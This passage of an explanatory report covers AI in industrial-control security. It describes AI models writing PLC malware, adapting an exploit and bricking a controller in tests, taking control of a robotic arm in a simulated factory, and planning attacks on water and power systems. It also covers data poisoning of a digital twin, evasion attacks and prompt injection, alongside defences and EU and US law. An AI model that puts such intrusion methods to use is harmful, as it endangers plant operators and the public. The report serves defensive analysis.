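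Dragos found no new industrial technique either. Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the main tool, whose 49 modules used methods that were already public. But Dragos estimates that work that would normally take days or weeks took hours. A separate program for controlling infected computers went from a basic version to a fully developed one within two days.

These time savings are estimates, since nobody knows how long the same attacker would have taken without AI. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it would benefit if operators followed its conclusion that they need more monitoring. Its finding that the techniques were old is more convincing, because a security vendor would gain more from announcing a new danger. Dragos says it has not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

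The August advisory on Siemens controllers describes a more direct threat. Attackers were using AI to write scripts that could read and change a PLC's memory, and disguising them as monitoring tools. They looked for PLCs exposed to the internet, including ones with default passwords or little protection. The agencies believe that AI greatly reduces the skill and time attackers need, but they describe the activity as likely reconnaissance and preparation. TechRadar's headline, that hackers were hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", goes further than the advisory. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed to AI the recent attacks that caused physical damage.

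### Tests on industrial controllers

In a study published in September 2026, the security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with the harder task of adapting an exploit to a different device. Its researchers already had a program that used a known flaw in one model of WAGO PLC to run their own code on it. They asked Claude to make the program work on a similar model, without the device's source code or the usual tools for observing its memory.

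The attempt worked, but only with a lot of human help. Claude followed false leads, and one session produced an exploit that did not work. The researchers switched to a stronger version, Claude Opus 4.6, and helped it analyse the firmware. The final stage cost $535.74 in computing and took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days. These figures exclude the earlier stages and the researchers' wages.

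Once the main problem was solved, Claude produced two working versions in 12 minutes that each made the PLC send a simple network message. The researchers then tried to extend this into lasting remote control, but one test program wrote to the wrong part of the memory and permanently disabled the PLC. That would have been a failure for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden, but it might have been enough for one who only wanted to stop the plant.

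Forescout concedes that without AI, the same researcher might have adapted the original exploit faster, more cheaply and without damaging the PLC. The study had no comparison group and covered one flaw on one device. Its cost estimate may soon be outdated, because more capable models than Opus 4.6 were available by September. Even the current price would hardly deter a state, and the test depended more on having a person who understood the firmware than on money.

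The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported much faster results on October 6, 2026. It built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including real PLCs and a robotic arm. Frontier AI models achieved all eight attack goals, according to Help Net Security. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model took control of the arm and moved it.

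In a test of the SCADA system, a model first changed the wrong version of the operators' screen. When that had no effect, it found the right one. It also discovered that one gateway had open connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder on that gateway could have sent false information to the operators and commands to the equipment at the same time.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, so they did not need difficult exploits like the one in Forescout's study. This probably explains much of the difference in speed. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. It also says the operators gave general directions, while Help Net Security says they supplied only the network's boundaries.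 The results are preliminary, and Booz Allen has not named the models, which makes the test hard to repeat.

The security vendor Frenos gave ten models information and asked them to use it to plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans 89.5 to 92.9 percent of the time. Among models with publicly available weights, the best non-American one did so 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker would not have had. Frenos did not test any of the plans on a real plant.

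### Does cheaper intrusion make attacks on models more likely?

Falsifying a learned controller's readings usually takes the same break-in as forging commands to a valve. If AI makes that break-in easier, it helps both attacks equally, and forging commands is still simpler. In the near future, AI may therefore increase ordinary sabotage much more than attacks on models.

However, more intruders inside plants means more people who could poison a data archive or hide slow damage from a learned alarm, if they had a reason to. AI could also help with the technical work of attacking a model, although the tests by Forescout, Booz Allen and Frenos did not cover this. Some attacks need no break-in, such as a sticker on a road sign or a planted message in a calendar invitation. The model may be the easiest target in those cases, so attacks on models are more likely to become common there than in refineries.

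### What would show that such attacks had become common

To show convincingly that an attacker caused a model's mistake, investigators would have to recover the input, run it through the same version of the model and reproduce the error. They would also have to show that the error disappeared when they removed the suspected change, and that someone had made the change on purpose. The evidence would be stronger if they found the same pattern at several unrelated sites, or found criminals selling ready-made patterns or stolen models for such attacks.

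Random checks could also help estimate how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly sample a model's decisions at random and have people label the inputs carefully. If reviewers could recognise any attack and found none in 3,000 sampled inputs, that would suggest that attacks made up less than about one input in 1,000. This estimate would be useful for a spam filter, but less so for a car that processes many pictures every second. A single altered sign could cause a crash and still appear in far less than a thousandth of the pictures, so investigators would learn more by examining crashes and near misses.

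Incident databases would be more useful if they recorded separately whether AI was the attacker's tool or the target. Reports to the authorities could include the same information, along with which model was running and whether its inputs still exist. A rise in confirmed attacks after such a change might at first reflect better reporting, so analysts would need to compare sites that had kept the same kinds of records throughout.

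## What keeps people safe when the model is wrong or compromised?

A wrong command to open a valve has the same effect whether an attack, drift or an unusual input caused it, so engineers can protect people without knowing how often attackers target models. They can make the model harder to mislead and design the rest of the machine so that a wrong output does little damage. Limits outside the model still work even if an attacker has replaced the model.

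### Adversarial training and its cost

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each training example, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the model's error. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer on the altered examples. The search takes several steps per example, so adversarial training needs several times as much computing as ordinary training.

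Training a model to resist attacks usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a camera model can tell an obstacle from a shadow by one strong clue, which is right in 90 percent of pictures. It can also use 1,000 faint clues, each a brightness difference of 0.005, which raise its accuracy to 99 percent. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.01 can reverse all the faint clues, turning +0.005 into −0.005, but can barely affect the strong one. A model that ignores the faint clues resists this attack, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures is only 90 percent.

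Adversarial training teaches this model to ignore the faint clues, which makes it right 90 percent of the time, with or without an attack. An ordinary model is right 99 percent of the time without an attack and perhaps never with one. Under Raff and colleagues' formula, adversarial training is worthwhile only if more than one input in 11 comes from an attacker. If the errors an attacker causes do 100 times as much harm as other errors, that threshold falls to about one in 1,000.

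Real models show the same trade-off. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adversarial training lowered a large image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2 to 87.3 percent but raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5 to 45.8 percent. Newer models do better but still fail often under attack, as the RobustBench results show. Adversarial training may also fail to prepare a model for a different kind of attack, which could explain why it made Fan and colleagues' simulated drone less safe.

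### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might still find a change that fools the model. Randomised smoothing guarantees protection against changes below a certain size. With this method, the device makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and uses the most common answer.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer, and p_B the probability that it receives the runner-up. An attacker cannot change the final answer with an alteration smaller than

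$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

$$R=0.25\times\big(1.28-(-1.28)\big)\approx 0.64$$

The guarantee works because altering the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most copies must still receive the same answer. In this example, an alteration of size 0.3 can lower the winning answer's share from 90 percent to about 75 percent at worst. An alteration of size 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent, and another answer could then tie with it.

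To get the size of an alteration, square the change to each input value, add the squares and take the square root. An attacker who changes many values can therefore change each of them only slightly without leaving the guaranteed range:

| Number of values changed | Largest equal change to each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 150,000 | 0.0017 |

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If they run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0017 is less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker that changes 1,000 values by 0.3 each has a size of about 9.5, far outside the guarantee.

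Smoothing also takes more computing time, since the device has to run the model many times for each input. It can only estimate p_A and p_B from those runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Adding more noise does not always increase R. If σ rises to 1 but p_A falls to 0.7 and p_B rises to 0.3, R falls to about 0.52. The guarantee also does not ensure that the original answer was right.

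### Why decoys and false readings get past it

A camera accurately records an inflatable decoy tank in a field, and the picture differs from one of an empty field by far more than R. If the model mistakes the decoy for a real tank, smoothing may only make that wrong answer more stable.

False sensor readings are also a problem because a controller has to respond to large changes in a tank's reported level. Opening the inlet is the correct response to a low reading, even when the reading is false. A model that ignored such changes would withstand the attack but could not control the tank.

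### Limits between the model and the valve

Plants can check a model's commands before carrying them out. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) describes a growing need for such checks, reporting on a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Of the AI systems already operating in respondents' plants, 26 percent could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. Respondents were not sure whether another 26 percent could. Such systems often combine products from an AI company, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of the three documents what the combination can do.

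Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends four checks between the AI and the controller:

- Reject target values outside the equipment's limits.
- Cap how fast a value can change.
- Flag anything outside the normal operating range.
- Require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

Some of the barriers around the ENEOS column work in a similar way. For example, if a valve could move by no more than one percentage point per second, it would take at least a minute to go from 20 to 80 percent open, which would give operators some time to react.

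Fixed limits on each command can still miss a dangerous combination of command and plant state. Opening an inlet to 60 percent may be harmless when a tank is nearly empty but dangerous when it is nearly full. A better guard also checks the state of the plant.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design pairs the learned controller with a much simpler one that engineers can analyse completely. A switch determines which of them commands the valves. Engineers set it up and run it as follows:

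1. They define the safe region, such as all levels below the top of a tank.
2. They write a simple controller that closes the inlet and opens the drain, and they work out how long it needs to stop the level rising.
3. They calculate the last moment at which this controller can still prevent an overflow, assuming that the learned controller does the worst possible thing until then.
4. While the plant runs, the switch regularly compares the level with that limit. If the limit is close, the simple controller takes over.
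5. The learned controller gets control back only when the plant is well inside the safe region, preferably after someone has found out what went wrong.

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres and its level rises by at most 0.05 metres a second. The switch checks the level every second, and the simple controller needs 20 seconds to stop the rise. In those 20 seconds the level can rise by 1 metre, and it can rise by another 0.05 metres between two checks. Control must therefore switch by

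$$10-(20\times 0.05)-(1\times 0.05)=8.95\text{ metres}$$

If the level is 8.94 metres at one check, the learned controller stays in charge. By the next check, the level can reach at most 8.99 metres. The simple controller then takes over, and 20 seconds later the level is at most 9.99 metres.

This calculation does not depend on the model, so the tank stays safe even if an attacker has changed every weight, as long as the engineers were right about the filling rate and the response time. If the drain were partly blocked and the response took 40 seconds, control would have to switch by the time the level reached 7.95 metres. The protection also prevents the learned controller from using the top 1.05 metres of the tank, and allowing for errors in the level sensor would take away a little more.

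The switch and the simple controller should run on separate hardware. At the US site where attackers disabled a PLC's safety shutdown by changing its program, they could have disabled a guard on the same PLC in the same way.

Simplex suits a tank because closing the inlet is an obvious safe action. A car on a motorway cannot simply stop, and a surgical robot may do harm if it lets go of tissue halfway through a cut. A simple controller for the car would also need to locate the road, perhaps from the same camera images that caused the model's error.

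### Why the guard needs its own sensor

If an attacker subtracts 1.5 metres from the level reading, and the switch uses that reading too, the switch receives 8.0 metres when the true level is 9.5 and leaves the learned controller in charge. The switch would act only at a reported level of 8.95 metres, when the true level would be 10.45 metres and the tank would already have overflowed.

The guard therefore needs its own sensor, wired separately from the network. A float that mechanically trips a switch at 8.95 metres would be enough, and an attacker on the network could not falsify its signal. A sensor that works on a different physical principle also helps against accidental faults, because foam that makes an ultrasonic sensor misread may not affect a float.

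If two sensors disagree, the guard cannot determine which one is wrong. For this tank, it can act on the higher reading, because stopping too early is safer than overflowing. An attacker who makes either sensor read too high can then halt production, but that is less harmful than a flood. The choice is harder for a tank that also must not run dry, such as one that supplies cooling water.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to check AI outputs against other sources, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. An operator can read a glass gauge at the tank without depending on the network.

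### BALLAST, a learned guard with a physics check

A safeguard can contain a learned model, which then needs protection too. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, October 2026) tests a system that regularly changes the network addresses of a plant's devices so that intruders cannot map them. These changes can delay control messages, so a learned simulation of the plant, called a digital twin, first predicts their physical effect. If the prediction comes too close to an alarm limit, the system keeps the current addresses.

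The twin retrains regularly on records from the plant's historian. An attacker who falsified some of those records could train it to approve unsafe changes. An independent check therefore tests whether the records obey conservation of mass, as Nijsse and colleagues did for shared alarms. For a tank that takes in 2.5 cubic metres of water an hour, the check permits a discrepancy of up to 0.35.

If the discrepancy is larger and the twin's predictions still match the readings, the twin has probably learned from falsified data, and the system alerts an operator. It also alerts the operator if the readings are consistent with the physics but the twin's predictions suddenly diverge from the readings.

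With 10 percent of the records poisoned, the twin approved an unsafe change in 78.5 percent of trials without these checks and 12.1 percent with them. The exact figures need some caution because the paper gives 100 trials for each kind of attack, and a simple count out of 100 would give a whole-number percentage. If about 12 of 100 attacks succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 20 percent.

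The water plant and its network of seven devices were simulated in software, but the twin's training records and the replayed background traffic came from the real SWaT plant. A successful attack meant that the twin approved an unsafe change of address, not that anyone opened a valve. An intruder who already knows a PLC's real address can still send it commands. The physics check fails if someone falsifies the sensor readings and command records so that they agree. It also misses small discrepancies, and one of 0.3 cubic metres an hour would add up to 3 cubic metres in ten hours.

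Another test gives better evidence for placing limits outside a learned policy. In 50 simulated half-hour runs, the full system always kept the plant within its safe range. Without the mechanism that blocks unsafe changes, there were eight violations, even though the learning program still received the twin's predictions. The predictions kept the plant within its safe range only when they were used to block actions. But 50 runs without a violation are still consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8 percent per run.

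*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same separation to a program that adjusts a factory's security settings. If a proposed change would break a hard limit, the system substitutes a safe action, such as leaving the settings alone. In simulated attacks on a factory, intruders reached the physical process 24.7 percent of the time with the existing defences, 7.1 percent with simple automatic rules and 3.3 percent with the learned program. All the versions obeyed the same hard limits, so the comparison does not show how much those limits contributed.

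### Network separation and one-way data

More than 70 percent of attacks on OT begin in office systems, according to a report by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory (described in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*, 2026). Network separation puts firewalls and an intermediate zone between the office and the plant, so a stolen office password does not give access to a PLC.

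Many plants are less isolated than their operators believe. The same report identified 19.6 million OT devices and services reachable from the internet in 2024. The number of exposed plants is smaller, because these devices and services shared 1.77 million internet addresses, about 11 per address, and several of the most common products were for managing buildings. Operators also cannot isolate equipment they don't know about. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) reports that only 21 percent of the 603 critical infrastructure leaders in a Honeywell survey had a complete inventory of their connected devices.

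Even a plant with no outside connection receives files on USB drives and engineers' laptops. In the SANS survey on AI threats, 24 percent of respondents named such media as a way in for attackers, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

When a model runs outside the plant, a data diode can physically enforce the one-way data export that CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer. The diode has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can come back along that path. An attacker who took over the model could then give the operators bad advice but could not send commands to the valves.

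This protection works well for a model that predicts when a pump will fail, since a person can read the prediction and order the repair. It cannot be used for a model that adjusts valves from the cloud, because that model needs a path back into the plant. Companies that want a model to control equipment can avoid the problem by running it on site.

### Running the plant by hand

CISA and ASD's ACSC want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Conventional automation is usually the easier choice, but an attack may disable it too.

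SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep production running safely by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that only 15 percent said they were fully capable. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that another 34 percent were partially capable and 40 percent did not know.

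Security chiefs were much more confident. All those who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attack took over the whole office network, and 62 percent expected to manage temporarily on manual controls. They were a smaller group and had an easier question, because losing the office network can leave the control systems intact. The two results therefore do not prove the chiefs wrong, but few of them had regularly tested their assumptions.

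In 2023, a SANS Institute survey found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. The later figure of 15 percent does not mean that preparedness fell, because keeping up safe production for two days is much harder than having such a plan.

The work is demanding. Operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes, or roughly 190 times in 48 hours. A whole plant may need many such adjustments at once, by people who still know how to make them. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two experienced employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk. Yet plant managers and frontline staff had to take part in only 58 percent of the leaders' practice exercises.

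SANS recommends practising at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Among organisations that tested their plans this often and fully included operational technology (OT) in their recovery planning, 46 percent expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 percent of all respondents. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies may be better at both preparing and recovering.

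Restarting the automatic controls can take longer than expected. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, described plants that had a backup of a controller but no longer had the engineer who knew why it was set up that way. He also mentioned two-week waits for a vendor's specialist to travel to the site. Backups of a learned controller could be even harder to judge, because its weights do not show why anyone chose that version.

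### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). Their main reason is reliability. A language model can produce false information that sounds plausible, and developers usually build some randomness into its answers, so the same question can get different replies.

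A pressure interlock set to 30 bar shuts down a reactor when the pressure reaches 30 bar, and engineers can test it by raising the pressure. A language model making the same decision might answer correctly in every test but wrongly in an emergency, when it reads a combination of alarms and operators' notes that it hasn't seen before. Someone could also plant a prompt injection in those notes.

The agencies' advice still allows language models to do other work, such as summarising maintenance records. But the boundary is not always clear, because an operator might ask a model whether a pump is safe to restart and follow the answer without checking it. The agencies want operators to learn how to verify AI outputs. They also recommend recording a model's actions under its own identity, which would let investigators distinguish its commands from those of a person or an ordinary program.

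### What the safeguards cost

In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security tools, 56 percent said their security tools raised operating costs and 59 percent said the tools made operations more complicated. Unplanned downtime cost an average of $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). The survey covered security tools in general, not the agencies' advice on AI.

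At that price, a false alarm that stopped a plant for four hours would cost about $1.15 million, so operators have a reason to set a guard to act as late as possible. But in the tank example, moving the switching point above 8.95 metres removes the guarantee. A faster drain or a shorter response time would let operators use more of the tank while keeping the guarantee.

Old equipment is another obstacle, and 42 percent of the leaders said their biggest cybersecurity risk was legacy machines that they cannot patch. In *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the website The IT Nerd quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, as saying that operators cannot isolate some old systems without causing serious operational problems. He was responding to the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations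 to Congress and the US administration. Strand thinks the advice is good but 15 or 20 years late, and that such reports often overlook what it takes to change a system that supplies power or water.

His objection is strongest for measures that require rebuilding a network. An operator can protect a tank without replacing its old controller by wiring a float switch directly to the inlet valve, although the work may have to wait for the next planned shutdown.

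## What does the law require of makers and operators?

Few laws deal specifically with learned models inside machines. Most duties depend on the kind of product, such as a car or a medical device, or on the service an operator provides, such as water supply. The European Union has added two broader laws. The Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets security requirements for products that can connect to a device or network. The AI Act regulates AI systems and sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk.

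### How the two European laws divide the field

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. The faulty servers behind the DJI and Shark vacuums would therefore count as part of the product. The act excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own security rules. It also excludes products developed exclusively for defence.

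The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The law firm Cooley notes that the change took effect on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives two new dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to models built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

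The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to models whose providers intend them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes models meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance. A controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which saves steam while separate interlocks keep the column safe, would probably fall outside the definition, even though its errors could push the process towards a limit.

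Machinery is now handled separately. According to an unofficial guide, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and they should apply by August 2, 2028.

| Product sold in the EU | Source of its security rules | High-risk AI duties |
|---|---|---|
| Home robots, connected toys, PLCs | Cyber Resilience Act | Depend on the model's purpose and the rules for the product |
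| Industrial machinery | Cyber Resilience Act | Through the machinery regulation, by August 2, 2028 |
| Medical devices | Medical-device regulations | From August 2, 2028, if the device needs an outside assessment |
| Cars | Vehicle-approval rules | Through later vehicle legislation |
| Purely military products | Neither act | None |

### Secure design

From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer may sell a connected product in the EU only if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements. The manufacturer must first assess the risks in writing, including risks to users' health and safety. The product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. It must also keep out unauthorised users and protect its data, commands and programs from tampering. A server that let one customer control thousands of other people's vacuums would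 fail these requirements.

Manufacturers must also check that parts from other suppliers do not weaken the product. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €600 million, 2.5 percent of that turnover.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and lists data poisoning, evasion attacks and attacks on confidentiality among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Providers that break the high-risk rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

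The December 2022 US law that introduced preapproved change plans also added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section sets security requirements for medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must show the FDA that its processes give reasonable assurance of security and must provide a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information, and a refusal may cost the maker more than a fine.

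UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run an approved system for managing cyber risks from design until the cars are on the road. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker cannot sell a vehicle in the EU without the approval.

The United States does not use this approval system. Instead, a Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 restricts suppliers. It bans connected passenger vehicles that contain certain software from China or Russia starting in model year 2027, and certain hardware from either country starting in model year 2030. The software includes programs for automated driving, so the rule can affect learned models. It does not require testing them, so a domestic model that misses altered stop signs would comply. The rule also excludes heavy vehicles, so it would not cover buses like the ones Ruter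 tested in Norway.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices since April 2024. It bans shared or easily guessed default passwords and requires makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The password rule would stop botnets such as Moobot from using known factory passwords, but it would not have prevented the faults in DJI's and Shark's servers.

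### Updates and support periods

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay throughout a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Security updates for consumer products must be free, and each must remain available for at least ten years after release.

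The act also requires manufacturers to switch on automatic security updates by default where appropriate, and to let users postpone them or opt out. Automatic updates suit a vacuum better than a PLC in a chemical plant. A manufacturer that is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. The warning would give owners time to disconnect a device before someone else acquires the company's internet domain, but the act does not require anyone to take over the updates.

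British law requires makers to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, but it does not set how long that period must be, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one.

Section 524B requires makers of medical devices to repair known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular schedule. They must also repair, as soon as possible and outside that schedule, critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires an approved system for managing software updates. If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software version or enter a safe state.

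### Reporting attacks and flaws

The first major duty under the Cyber Resilience Act took effect on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that they learn attackers are exploiting. They must send these reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

The duty covers products sold years before the act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under Commission guidance from July 2026, the duty continues after a product's support has ended. But manufacturers do not have to search all their old products for attacks. According to TechTarget, they also do not have to report routine bugs or vulnerabilities that they patched before anyone exploited them.

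The act's fines for breaching this duty do not apply until December 11, 2027, although Article 71 brought forward the reporting rules and the chapter on assessment bodies. Even then, micro and small companies will not be fined for missing the first, 24-hour deadline.

Operators have separate duties. In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires many energy, water, health and chemical companies to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents under national law. The United States has no comparable rule in effect across its infrastructure. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties depend on a final rule from CISA. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent that rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11.

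| Rules | Who reports | Main deadlines | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report later | In effect since September 11 |
| NIS2 | Essential and important operators | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report after a month | Applies through national laws |
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Usually 15 days after a serious incident; sooner for deaths and infrastructure failures | Takes practical effect with the high-risk duties |
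| CIRCIA | US infrastructure companies | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule pending |

CISA estimated that the rule it proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These organisations would have to keep records of reported incidents for two years, and CISA could issue subpoenas and go to court, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The final rule may differ. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, but CISA has missed several deadlines.

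CISA improved its voluntary reporting form in November. MeriTalk reports that the form now has more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering or an insider. These questions should help CISA connect related intrusions. They would be less useful for identifying an attack on a model, since the victim may have mistaken the attack for an ordinary error.

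### Proof before sale

Most manufacturers will be able to certify their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act. They must document the design, risks and test results, declare that the product complies, and attach the CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements. They must keep the documents for at least ten years.

The act imposes stricter checks on "important" products. Class I includes home assistants, smart locks, security cameras and toys that talk or film. Makers can certify these products themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or an equivalent scheme; otherwise, an outside body must assess them. Class II products, which include firewalls and tamper-resistant chips, always need outside involvement. Makers can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover for skipping the required assessment, and up to €5 million or 1 percent for misleading the authorities.

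A product's class depends on its core function, so building a voice assistant into a refrigerator does not by itself trigger the stricter checks.

High-risk systems under the AI Act need their own conformity assessment, with documentation, risk management, human oversight and controls on training data. A connected product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if its declaration shows the necessary level of protection. The maker must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

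### A home robot sold in 2028

Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 million begins selling a cleaning robot in the EU in January 2028. The robot has wheels, a small arm and a camera, and it uses a machine-learning model to recognise people, pets and stairs. The company adapted the model from one in a public library.

Before selling the robot, the company must assess how someone could misuse it, including whether an intruder could injure a person with the arm. It must also examine the borrowed software and list the components. Cleaning is the robot's core function, so the company can probably do its own certification. If the company sold the robot mainly as a security camera that patrols the home, the robot would be in Class I.

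It is less certain whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, and two robots with the same model could have different duties. The camera model has a safety function if the company intends it to stop the arm from hitting a child, but probably not if it only plans an efficient cleaning route and a separate bumper protects people. Under the Act's general rule for models in products, the product's own safety law must also require an outside assessment. If the robot legally counts as machinery, the duties would come through the machinery regulation instead.

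The company expects customers to use the robot for eight years, so five years of support would not be enough. For a robot sold in January 2028, support would run until January 2036. A security update released in June 2034 would have to remain available until June 2044, long after most of the robots had been scrapped.

Suppose the company learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw to watch customers through the cameras. It must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Once a repair or other remedy is available, it has 14 days to send a final report. It must also tell affected customers how they can protect themselves. The maximum fine for failing to report would be €15 million, because 2.5 percent of its turnover is only €2.5 million.

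If the robot instead falls down the stairs because a shadow causes an error in its camera model, nobody has attacked it, and the accident would fall mainly under product-safety law. The company might not know at first whether an attack or an error caused the fall.

### Do the rules fit models as well as code?

Critics can argue that the Cyber Resilience Act was written for ordinary programs. It defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", but a model's weights are numbers. The Act still covers a robot as a whole, including its model. It is less clear whether the required list of components must include the weights, because the list covers components in the product's software. A company might list the program that runs the model but leave out where the weights came from. An investigator would need that information if someone found a backdoor in the public version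 of the model.

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is also easier to apply to code than to machine learning models. A regulator can check whether a server verifies who owns a vacuum. Researchers already know that small changes can fool most camera models, but the act does not ban them all, because it counts only weaknesses that an attacker could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". It gives no threshold for this, so a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether the one car that missed altered stop signs in the road-sign tests has such a weakness.

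The act requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. This is often possible with ordinary code, because a programmer can add a missing check without changing anything else. Retraining a model to resist an attack, however, may also change its answers to harmless pictures, so that the security update changes how the product functions. The act requires regular security tests but does not limit negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

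The law still fits the most common known attacks on household devices rather well, because the act directly addresses missing permission checks and other faults in ordinary software. Its protection of programs and data against tampering should also cover a stored model file, whether the weights are legally classed as a program or as data.

The objection is therefore strongest for evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. The AI Act covers these attacks more explicitly, but its full requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. A home robot that is not classed as high-risk would have to meet only the Cyber Resilience Act's general duty to provide security appropriate to the risk. Technical standards could make that duty more precise by specifying which attacks to test for and how often a model may fail.

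### Do compliance costs delay repairs?

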